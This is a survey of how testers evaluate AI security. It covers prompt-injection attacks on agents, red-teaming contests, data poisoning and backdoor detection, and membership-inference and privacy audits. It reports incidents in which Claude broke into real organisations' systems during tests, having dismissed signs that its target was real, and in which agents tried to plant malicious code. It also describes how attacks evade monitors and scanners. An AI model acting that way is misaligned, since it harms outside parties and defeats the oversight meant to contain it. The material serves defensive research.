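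Their explanation for the gap is still plausible. Most of the defences check whether text looks like an injection, and an attacker can keep rewording it until it doesn't. He and colleagues instead trained a model to check whether its next action serves the user's request, which stays the same however the attacker words the injection. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 cases. But they were testing their own defence, and the history of the 12 others is a good reason to wait until somebody else has attacked it before relying on the result.

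In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that browse the web. They built 360 pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice asking the agent to sign in again. The buttons on these pop-ups led to a fake login page, a permission request or a malicious download, and the address behind the button didn't appear on screen. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the unsafe action, for example by typing something into the fake login page.

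In the adaptive version, a language model had information on how the defence worked and up to ten tries to get each page past it. The adapted pages succeeded 91.87% of the time on average against agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% against agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. The original pages had already averaged about 78% and 81%, and most of the defences barely worked even against those.

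A few defences did do much worse against adaptive pages. With SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots, the attack success rate on the second type of agent rose from 15.9% on the original pages to 80.6% on adaptive ones. Several defences had also cut attack success to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated what the attacker wanted. An outdated set of attacks could therefore have misled a tester as easily as a fixed one.

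Zhang and colleagues trained a new detector on their original pages, and it stopped those pages completely. It also flagged 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, which would make it very annoying to use.

### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests need far fewer runs than adaptive attacks. Eighty AgentDojo cases take 80 runs, while an adaptive search with 800 queries per case could take 64,000. A developer can also rerun fixed tests after every update to see whether something has broken, and two laboratories can compare their results. Results from adaptive attacks are harder to compare, because a low success rate might only mean that the attacker wasn't very good.

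Some attackers can't practise on their target. For example, someone who plants instructions on a web page may never find out which agents read it or how they responded. Dhouib and colleagues limit their claims for their defence, RAISED, to attacks that haven't been adapted to the model. RAISED trains a model to respond to a document containing an injection as it would to the clean document. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised the model's utility under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%.

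Dhouib and colleagues also tried a program that learns to attack a particular model. For most combinations of model and defence, its reward stayed at zero, so it had nothing to learn from. They write that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and they leave open whether RAISED is robust to adaptive attacks.

Their restriction makes less sense for a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker who can't query a stranger's assistant can subscribe to the same service and practise there. Practising on a different agent might also work. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on one model and tried them on agents using two other models behind the same defences. The pages succeeded 84% to 95% of the time.

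Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. On the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, RAISED and Spotlighting both had an attack success rate of 0.9%. But Spotlighting only changes how outside text is presented to the model, and Nasr and colleagues had beaten it 99% of the time on Gemini. An agent that fails a fixed test has a real problem, but passing is only weak evidence that it will resist new attacks.

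### Attack competitions

Public competitions get many people to write new attacks at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Gray Swan (2025), the AI security company that hosted it, says the contest had 44 harmful behaviours as targets and awarded $171,800 in prizes.

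A later contest focused on indirect injection and required the agent to hide what it had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably harder to hijack, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

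The 0.5% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.5 understates the risk because it includes every failed draft that participants tried. As with the malware scanner, an attacker needs only one attack that works. About 60 of the roughly 12,000 attempts succeeded, and participants found a working attack for 13 of the model's 37 scenarios.

Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most robust model tested, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the sampled attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A tester with a limited budget might therefore do well to develop attacks on the most robust model available. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

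Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that real attackers usually lack. But they had to succeed in a single turn and couldn't respond to what the agent did next. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often attacks will succeed in practice.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the contest. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI argues that tests have to keep changing because attackers change their methods, and says it will use the contest data to improve its measurements. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading US models, and that testers could get them to send phishing emails and run malware.

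In October 2026, Gray Swan launched a contest on indirect injection with $300,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The best attacker on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. If the number of such people keeps falling, testers will have to rely more on automated attacks, which in 2025 still missed some weaknesses that people found.

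### What developers report

Developers' own figures have improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded when Anthropic added safeguards that scan incoming data and block dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, the success rate was 3.7%, so the zero result applies to the whole product and not to the model alone.

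Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also says the filters against hacking misuse will block some harmless requests, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

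### Keeping agent tests isolated

An agent that fails a hijacking test may actually send an email or delete a file. Zhang and colleagues therefore used copies of websites hosted on their own machines, made-up passwords and harmless downloads.

Telling an agent that it is in a simulation isn't enough to keep a test contained. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The prompt said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it access. One model noticed signs that its target was real but reasoned its way to dismissing them. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents that had deliberately been given internet access tried to get malicious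 code into an open-source project and left instructions that other agents later used.

Testers should therefore attack the test environment before they put an agent in it, as Gray Swan does, and monitor the agent while it runs. Three US agencies published guidance on such incidents in October 2026, after four AI companies had disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing. The guidance's definition of an incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder. If that is right, the definition wouldn't cover an agent's escape caused by a successful injection during a hijacking test.

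## How do testers look for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors?

An attack contest is unlikely to uncover a backdoor, because the contestants don't know the trigger. A backdoored model behaves normally without it, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

Testers therefore examine either the training process or the finished model. A bank that trains its own fraud detector on customers' reports can measure how easily someone could poison the training. A bank that downloads a finished model usually can't see the training data, so it has to look for signs of tampering in the model itself. (Loading a model file can also run malicious code, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) leaves that to ordinary malware scanners.)

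### Planting known poison

Testers find out how easily an attacker could poison a training process by poisoning it themselves. They choose a trigger and a harmless behaviour, add a known number of poisoned examples to a copy of the training data, train a model on it, and measure how often the trigger produces the behaviour. They repeat this with more or fewer examples to learn roughly how many an attacker would need. They can then estimate whether an attacker could get that many into the real data.

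*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published experiment of this kind, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

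The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by over 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

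Testers who report resistance to poisoning as a percentage of the data can make a large training set look much safer than it is. Poisoning 0.1% of a huge collection of web pages would be an enormous job, but an attacker who needs only 250 pages could write them in a few days.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026, so the figure of 250 may not apply to subtler backdoors in bigger models. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.)

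Few testers can afford to train a large model several times. In some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues avoided full training runs by taking a public model with 6.9 billion parameters from halfway through its training and continuing with poisoned data. They also tested the model with phrases similar to the trigger to see how precise the backdoor was. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

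Clean data can also make poison stronger if the model trains on both together. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

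They suggest that the clean lists help by providing a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can't tell which one goes with German. The clean lists contain the same task without the hidden influence, which leaves only the name to explain the German. Adding more poisoned lists instead worked poorly, with twenty times as many producing German in at most 4% of answers.

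A tester who trained a model on the poison alone would have concluded that the poison was harmless, so testers need to plant it in a realistic mixture of data.

### Screening the data

Developers also try to catch poisoned examples before training, usually by having a program or a language model read the data and reject anything suspicious. *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function* (Li, 2025) instead uses influence functions to find examples that have an unusual effect on the model. These functions estimate how much each training example contributes to a given output, so an example can stand out even if its wording looks normal. They have traditionally required too much computation to use on large models.

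Content screening has performed poorly against people trying to evade it. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues found that people could still fine-tune GPT models on poisoned data despite moderation systems meant to prevent it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave but would pass a monitor similar to the company's own. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Anthropic also uses other defences, and a real attacker might not be able to practise against the monitor.

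Some poisoned data contains no visible sign of the poison. Anthropic has reported that a model with a preference for owls can pass it on to another model through lists of numbers, if both models started from the same base model. Clarke and colleagues' German lists worked in a similar way. Their results also mean that a developer can't safely approve two datasets separately and then combine them, because the clean dataset may activate the poison in the other.

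### Reconstructing a trigger

If the model is finished, the tester can try to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. Neural Cleanse (2019) does this for image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the founding works on backdoor defence.

Suppose a traffic-sign reader recognises five signs, and a small yellow square on any sign makes it answer "speed limit". The tester has the model and some clean pictures but knows nothing about the square. For each class t, the tester searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

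average of L(g(x′), t) + λ · size(m), where x′ = (1 - m) · x + m · p

The mask determines which pixels change, and the pattern determines their new values. The loss L is low when the classifier g assigns the altered picture to class t. The penalty, weighted by λ (lambda), keeps the mask small. The search returns the smallest patch it can find that makes g assign nearly every picture to class t.

Every class has such a patch, because a large enough one can cover the original sign with a picture of another. A class with a backdoor needs a much smaller patch. Suppose the five patches cover 62, 58, 70, 65 and 9 pixels. The median is 62, and the sizes differ from it by 0, 4, 8, 3 and 53 pixels, so the median difference is 4. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 6. It flags any patch more than two of these units below the median.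 The 9-pixel patch for "speed limit" is almost nine units below, so the tester would flag that class and then try the patch on new pictures to confirm the backdoor.

This works only if the trigger is small and makes the model predict one particular class. A faint change to the whole picture would not produce an unusually small mask. Neither would a trigger such as a person wearing glasses, which attackers can set up by mislabelling unaltered photographs.

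### TrojAI

In 2019, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop detectors for backdoors, which it called trojans. The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, appeared in January 2026.

The programme was a series of contests. For each round, NIST trained clean and backdoored models and published some of them for practice. Research teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen, using machines with no internet connection. Because the teams couldn't inspect the test models by hand, the results measured how well detection works without human help. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds covered text classifiers, game-playing policies, malware detectors and language models.

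Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models, but it took a lot of computing power. Detectors that looked for statistical oddities in the weights were much faster, but did much worse on large models than on small ones. They did best on small models when the tester had similar clean models for comparison. Detectors for one kind of model often failed on another, and adapting them took considerable work.

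Some models have backdoors that nobody planted. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images stand on grass, the classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can use this shortcut as a trigger. A scanner that detects such a shortcut has found a real weakness, but not proof that anyone tampered with the model.

The contests may also have used backdoors that were easier to find than real ones. To enter the 2024 language-model round, a backdoored model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker who can use a trigger repeatedly might accept a lower rate, which could leave fewer traces in the model.

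Their report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and too computationally demanding for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

### Scanning language models

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that works on at least one type of language-model backdoor (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). Models often memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The scanner therefore gets the model to output poisoned examples instead of searching the whole vocabulary for the trigger.

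The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it generate text from there. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word, then collects fragments that recur in the outputs. Some of these fragments may contain the trigger.

The scanner then puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a backdoor: the model's attention to the fragment is unusually low while it processes the question, it becomes more certain about its next words, and its answer differs from its usual one. The scanner tests the ten fragments that best match these signs on more questions, and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

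The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the trigger appeared. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected 10 of 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, while an earlier scanner, ICLScan, detected five, even though the researchers had given ICLScan information about what the backdoor did.

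A scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger to detect a backdoor. In a study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time. They warn, however, that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. In a public collection of 10,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, a scanner with an 88% detection rate would find about nine of the ten, but even a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag about 100 clean models.

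### Looking at activations and weights

A model's activations are the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers recorded activations from 40 backdoored language models, with and without the trigger in the text. They averaged each group and used the difference between the averages as a simple detector, called a linear probe, to classify new inputs. When they used the best layer for each backdoor, the probe scored a triggered input higher than a clean one about 94% of the time on average. The probes worked best on models trained to misbehave immediately after the trigger.

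*LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, in models that switched from English to French or German. But the researchers in both studies already knew the triggers, so such detectors may be more useful for monitoring a model in operation. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for spikes in activations to reject triggered prompts as they arrive, and its evaluation counts both the attacks it rejects and the harmless prompts it lets through.

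Testers can sometimes find a backdoor trigger in a model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from those of the suspect fine-tuned model and scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. Ranking tokens by this score is nearly useless by itself, because unrelated clean models give similar rankings. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most.

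The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Without correction, it also flagged two of six clean models, but a version that corrected for differences in how much the models had changed during fine-tuning flagged none.

Khilar then attacked the method by training eight backdoored models with a penalty for leaving this trace in the weights. The method failed on all eight, and their backdoors still worked every time. Scale may also be a problem, as with TrojAI's weight detectors. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion.

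### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor. If a scanner catches 88% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 1% to about 0.12%. If half of all backdoors have triggers of a type the scanner can't find, and it catches 88% of the rest, a clean result lowers the chance only to 0.56%. Nobody knows what proportion of backdoors have such triggers, and an attacker who has read about the scanner will probably choose one that it misses.

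Backdoors can have many kinds of trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and cites others that activate when someone fine-tunes the model or when several short strings appear at different points in a conversation. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. BAIT, a scanner that searches for suspicious outputs, flagged none of the models with this backdoor. Another detector found the backdoor only when its test inputs were long enough to activate it.

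A trigger based on meaning is also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner by letting this model write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They didn't run the complete scanner, but it would have had very little relevant text to analyze. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

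### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how to build backdoors that are impossible to detect in practice, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. If that assumption holds, better scanners will not find every backdoor.

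In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells applicants a tiny change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

One backdoor construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let computers check who issued a software update. The company adds a check that treats small details of the form as a signature on the rest and changes the decision if the signature is valid. Only someone with the company's secret key can produce a valid signature. A tester who can only submit forms would have to forge a signature to find any form on which the model behaves differently from the original. The guarantee against such testers assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently. It does not cover testers who can read the model's parameters.

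Two other kinds of backdoor stay hidden even from a tester who has the parameters and all the training data. They apply to simple models whose training starts by drawing random numbers. The company draws these numbers from a source rigged with a hidden pattern, then trains the model honestly on the bank's data.

To find the pattern in a model that uses random Fourier features, a tester would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of telling random noise apart from points that lie in evenly spaced layers along a secret direction. This is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. For networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, the tester would have to solve sparse principal component analysis, which here means detecting that noisy data is slightly more spread out along a secret direction that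 involves only a few of the measurements. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers have good reasons to think they are.

These models are much simpler than today's language models, but Khilar cites later work that extends undetectable backdoors to pretrained image classifiers. Khilar also cites a method for building backdoors into certain deep networks that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect.

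Attackers who can only poison data have less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a model that learns its trigger rule only from the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from those examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model. However, the proof doesn't show how a defender could get the labelled examples, and a tester facing an unknown backdoor usually has none.

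A bank that trains its own model on outside data faces a more limited attacker than one that accepts trained weights from an unknown source.

### What records can do that tests cannot

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor can still ask where the model came from. Provenance records list who trained the model and what data and code they used, and a digital signature can show that nobody has changed the file since the developer released it. Records also help when another model generated the training data. A reader can't tell from a list of numbers that the model that generated it had an unwanted trait, but a record naming that model gives the developer a model to investigate.

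Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger version, in which the company gives the bank a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or make sure they were truly random, because the company could plant the backdoors they describe by tampering with those numbers alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The approach also works only if the bank has specified how to train the model, which it won't have done if it is paying for the company's expertise as well as its computers.

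Accurate records can't make the data safe. A developer might know the address of every web page in a training set and still not know that 250 of them are poisoned. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. Insiders may also have permission to change both the training and the records. The TrojAI report mentions an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged the company's model training.

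Records become more useful once someone has found poisoned data, because the developer can look up which models learned from the bad source and retrain them without it. The developer could instead try to remove the backdoor from the finished model, but Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem. They also cite research on language models in which training meant to remove a backdoor sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

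## How do testers measure leaks of training data and theft of a model?

People who can't see a model's training data can sometimes learn about it from the model. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV patients, to predict which drugs will suit them, and lets outside doctors query it. Anyone who works out that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has HIV. Working out whether a particular record was in the training data is called membership inference, and it is the simplest and most widely used privacy test. Testers also try to recover the contents of the training data and to copy the model.

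### Why average accuracy is misleading

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it learns from. The simplest attack therefore guesses that a record is a member (part of the training data) if its loss is below some threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, because an easy image gets a low loss whether or not the model has trained on it.

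An average can also hide a serious leak. Suppose one attack identifies 1,000 people out of a million with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first does real harm.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend that testers instead report an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) at a very low false-positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The TPR is the share of members that the attack flags, and the FPR is the share of non-members that it flags. If 1,000 of a city's 500,000 residents are in the hospital's data, an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1% flags 100 patients and 4,990 other people, so only about 2% of the people it flags are patients. With the same TPR and an FPR of 0.001%, it flags 100 patients and about five other people.

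### Shadow models and LiRA

Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which accounts for the difficulty of each record. The tester trains many shadow models of the same kind as the target, each on a random half of the available data. With 256 shadow models, each record is in the training data of exactly 128.

For each record, the tester notes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct answer and converts it to

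φ = log(p / (1 - p))

which roughly follows a normal distribution. The tester fits one normal curve to the 128 models that trained on the record and another to the 128 that didn't, then queries the target model and divides the height of the first curve at the target's φ by the height of the second.

Suppose the target gives a record a probability of 0.97, so φ is 3.48. If φ averages 4 in models that trained on the record and 1 in models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the ratio is about 19, which is good evidence of membership. For an easy record, the averages might be 3.7 and 3.3, and the same probability would give a ratio of about 1, which isn't evidence either way.

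On CIFAR-10, LiRA was only slightly more accurate than the loss attack (63.8% against 59.4%). But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training set's members and the loss attack identified none. An older attack with an accuracy of just 53.5% identified 2.2%.

Each shadow model took about six minutes to train, so training 256 of them one after another would take about a day, which is practical for small image classifiers. For a quicker check, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) suggests monitoring the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data. This ratio is closely related to LiRA's success, and testers can calculate it without running an attack.

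### Planting canaries

A developer who controls the training can plant artificial records, called canaries, and check whether the model gives them away. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, did this with Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They generated 6,000 canaries, planted a random half and held back the rest. After training, they gave each canary a score:

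score = log P(canary | fine-tuned model) - log P(canary | original model)

Subtracting the original model's figure corrects for text that was already easy to predict. If the planted canaries tend to score higher than the held-back ones, the model is leaking which texts were in its training data. Mitchell and colleagues also gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary and checked whether it could produce the next ten. They again compared planted and held-back canaries, because a model can guess some endings without having seen them.

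The choice of canary affects the result. Ordinary text may leave little trace, while strings of random tokens can be too strange for the model to learn in a short fine-tuning run. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write unusual text by increasing the randomness of its word choices. In some tests of privacy-protected training, these canaries leaked when no other kind gave a significant signal, so a tester using only the other kinds would have missed the leak.

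Some organisations keep the fine-tuned model private and release only text it generates. Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on 100,000 emails generated this way and could still detect the canaries, though less well than with the original model. However, they had planted each canary ten times, and the canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, far more than most developers would accept.

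### Turning an attack into a bound on privacy loss

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Adding or removing a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each record's influence and adding random noise during training.

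(This ε is unrelated to the limit on changes in an evasion test.) One possible outcome is that an attack flags the record. Its probability is the TPR if the record was in the data and the FPR if it wasn't, so the guarantee requires

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR - δ) / FPR)

With a TPR of 0.10, an FPR of 0.001 and a δ of 0.00001, ε is at least ln(99.99), or about 4.6. If the developer had promised an ε of 2, the promise would be false, because an ε of 2 allows a TPR of at most 0.0074 at that FPR. The developer would then have to look for a mistake in the proof or the code.

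The tester still has to allow for sampling error. Suppose the figures come from 3,000 trials with the record and 3,000 without it, and the attack flagged the record in 300 of the first set and three of the second. Three false alarms are too few to estimate the FPR precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be almost three times as high. At 95% confidence, the tester can claim only that ε is at least about 3.4.

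Strictly, each trial also needs a newly trained model. Testers can avoid this by planting many canaries in one training run and using statistics designed for that case. According to *UniAud* (2025), this can save a thousand or more runs. But *Detectability without Interference* (2026) finds that one-run audits are still weaker than audits with many runs, and that canaries planted together can interfere with one another.

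The lower bounds on privacy loss that audits measure are often far below the guaranteed ε. *UniAud* cites audits of training with a guaranteed ε of 4 that found an ε of at least 1.3 with black-box access and 2.2 with white-box access, so the actual privacy loss could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4. Part of the gap may come from weak canaries. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), canaries designed by an optimiser gave bounds several times higher than earlier canaries did when the guarantee was loose, though the gains were less consistent at an ε of 1.

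### Tests that measured the date instead

The hospital can hold back some of its own records for comparison, but outside researchers testing a language model usually have to collect their texts afterwards. Several published tests used Wikipedia articles from before the model's training cutoff as members and later articles as non-members. But an article about a 2024 election can't have been in data collected in 2023, so a program can identify it as a non-member without querying the model.

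*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that this was a serious problem. Classifiers that never queried the model did better than the published attacks on the same texts. In *SoK* (2024), a classifier based only on which words each text contained also separated members from non-members much better than chance.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tested the explanation by running Min-K% Prob, a popular membership test, on two sets of Wikipedia text that the model had never trained on, one older and one from after 2023. The test still separated the two sets. When members and non-members came from the same period, the attacks in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) did barely better than chance on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

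Differences in topic or format cause the same error. Matching the two groups on average may not be enough, because their most unusual texts can still differ, and a test at a very low false positive rate depends on those texts.

### Retraining models for a fair test

These results left open whether language models leak little about membership or the attacks were weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion parameters to run LiRA properly. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

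Under normal training conditions, the AUC was always below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with a billion. Models leaked more when trained repeatedly on the same data. The AUC for one model reached 0.797 after ten passes through its data, but large language models often see most of their data only once.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and intermediate versions. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and picked one document from each pair at random. They then re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining with the picked documents added. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order without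 those documents, which made it an almost perfect comparison.

Adding a new document once usually left a trace. In 85.4% of pairs, the added document's likelihood rose more than its partner's. But the traces varied so much that the AUC was 0.767 and the attack caught only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. Correcting for the noise in each document's score raised the share caught to 8.8%. If 0.2% of the candidate documents were members, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the uncorrected attack would be false alarms. Attacks without a comparison model did worse, with an AUC of at most 0.566.

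With a threshold set separately for each source, the attack detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of research papers. The TPR for papers rose with the number of copies, from 6% for one copy to 41% for four and 79% for eight, although each figure rests on only about 100 pairs.

Testing for a whole collection is much easier, because small traces add up. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on the collection. The tester needs 87 pairs if the comparison is an earlier published version of the model. The matching is essential, because training on some research papers also raised the likelihood the model assigned to other papers that were not in its training data. When the researchers compared 13 such papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as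 training data more than 99.9% of the time.

These results cover one small model at one stage of its training. Fine-tuned models, which learn from less data, can be easier to attack. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack with an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets. On one of them, the attack identified 19.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

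### Recovering memorised text

A language model can also repeat its training data. In the standard test, the tester takes 100 tokens from a document that the model trained on, enters the first 50, and checks whether the model produces the next 50 exactly.

Exact matching misses some leaks. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage whose measured probability of exact reproduction was zero, though the model had an 86% chance of producing a version within five small edits. Larger models in the study were generally at greater risk.

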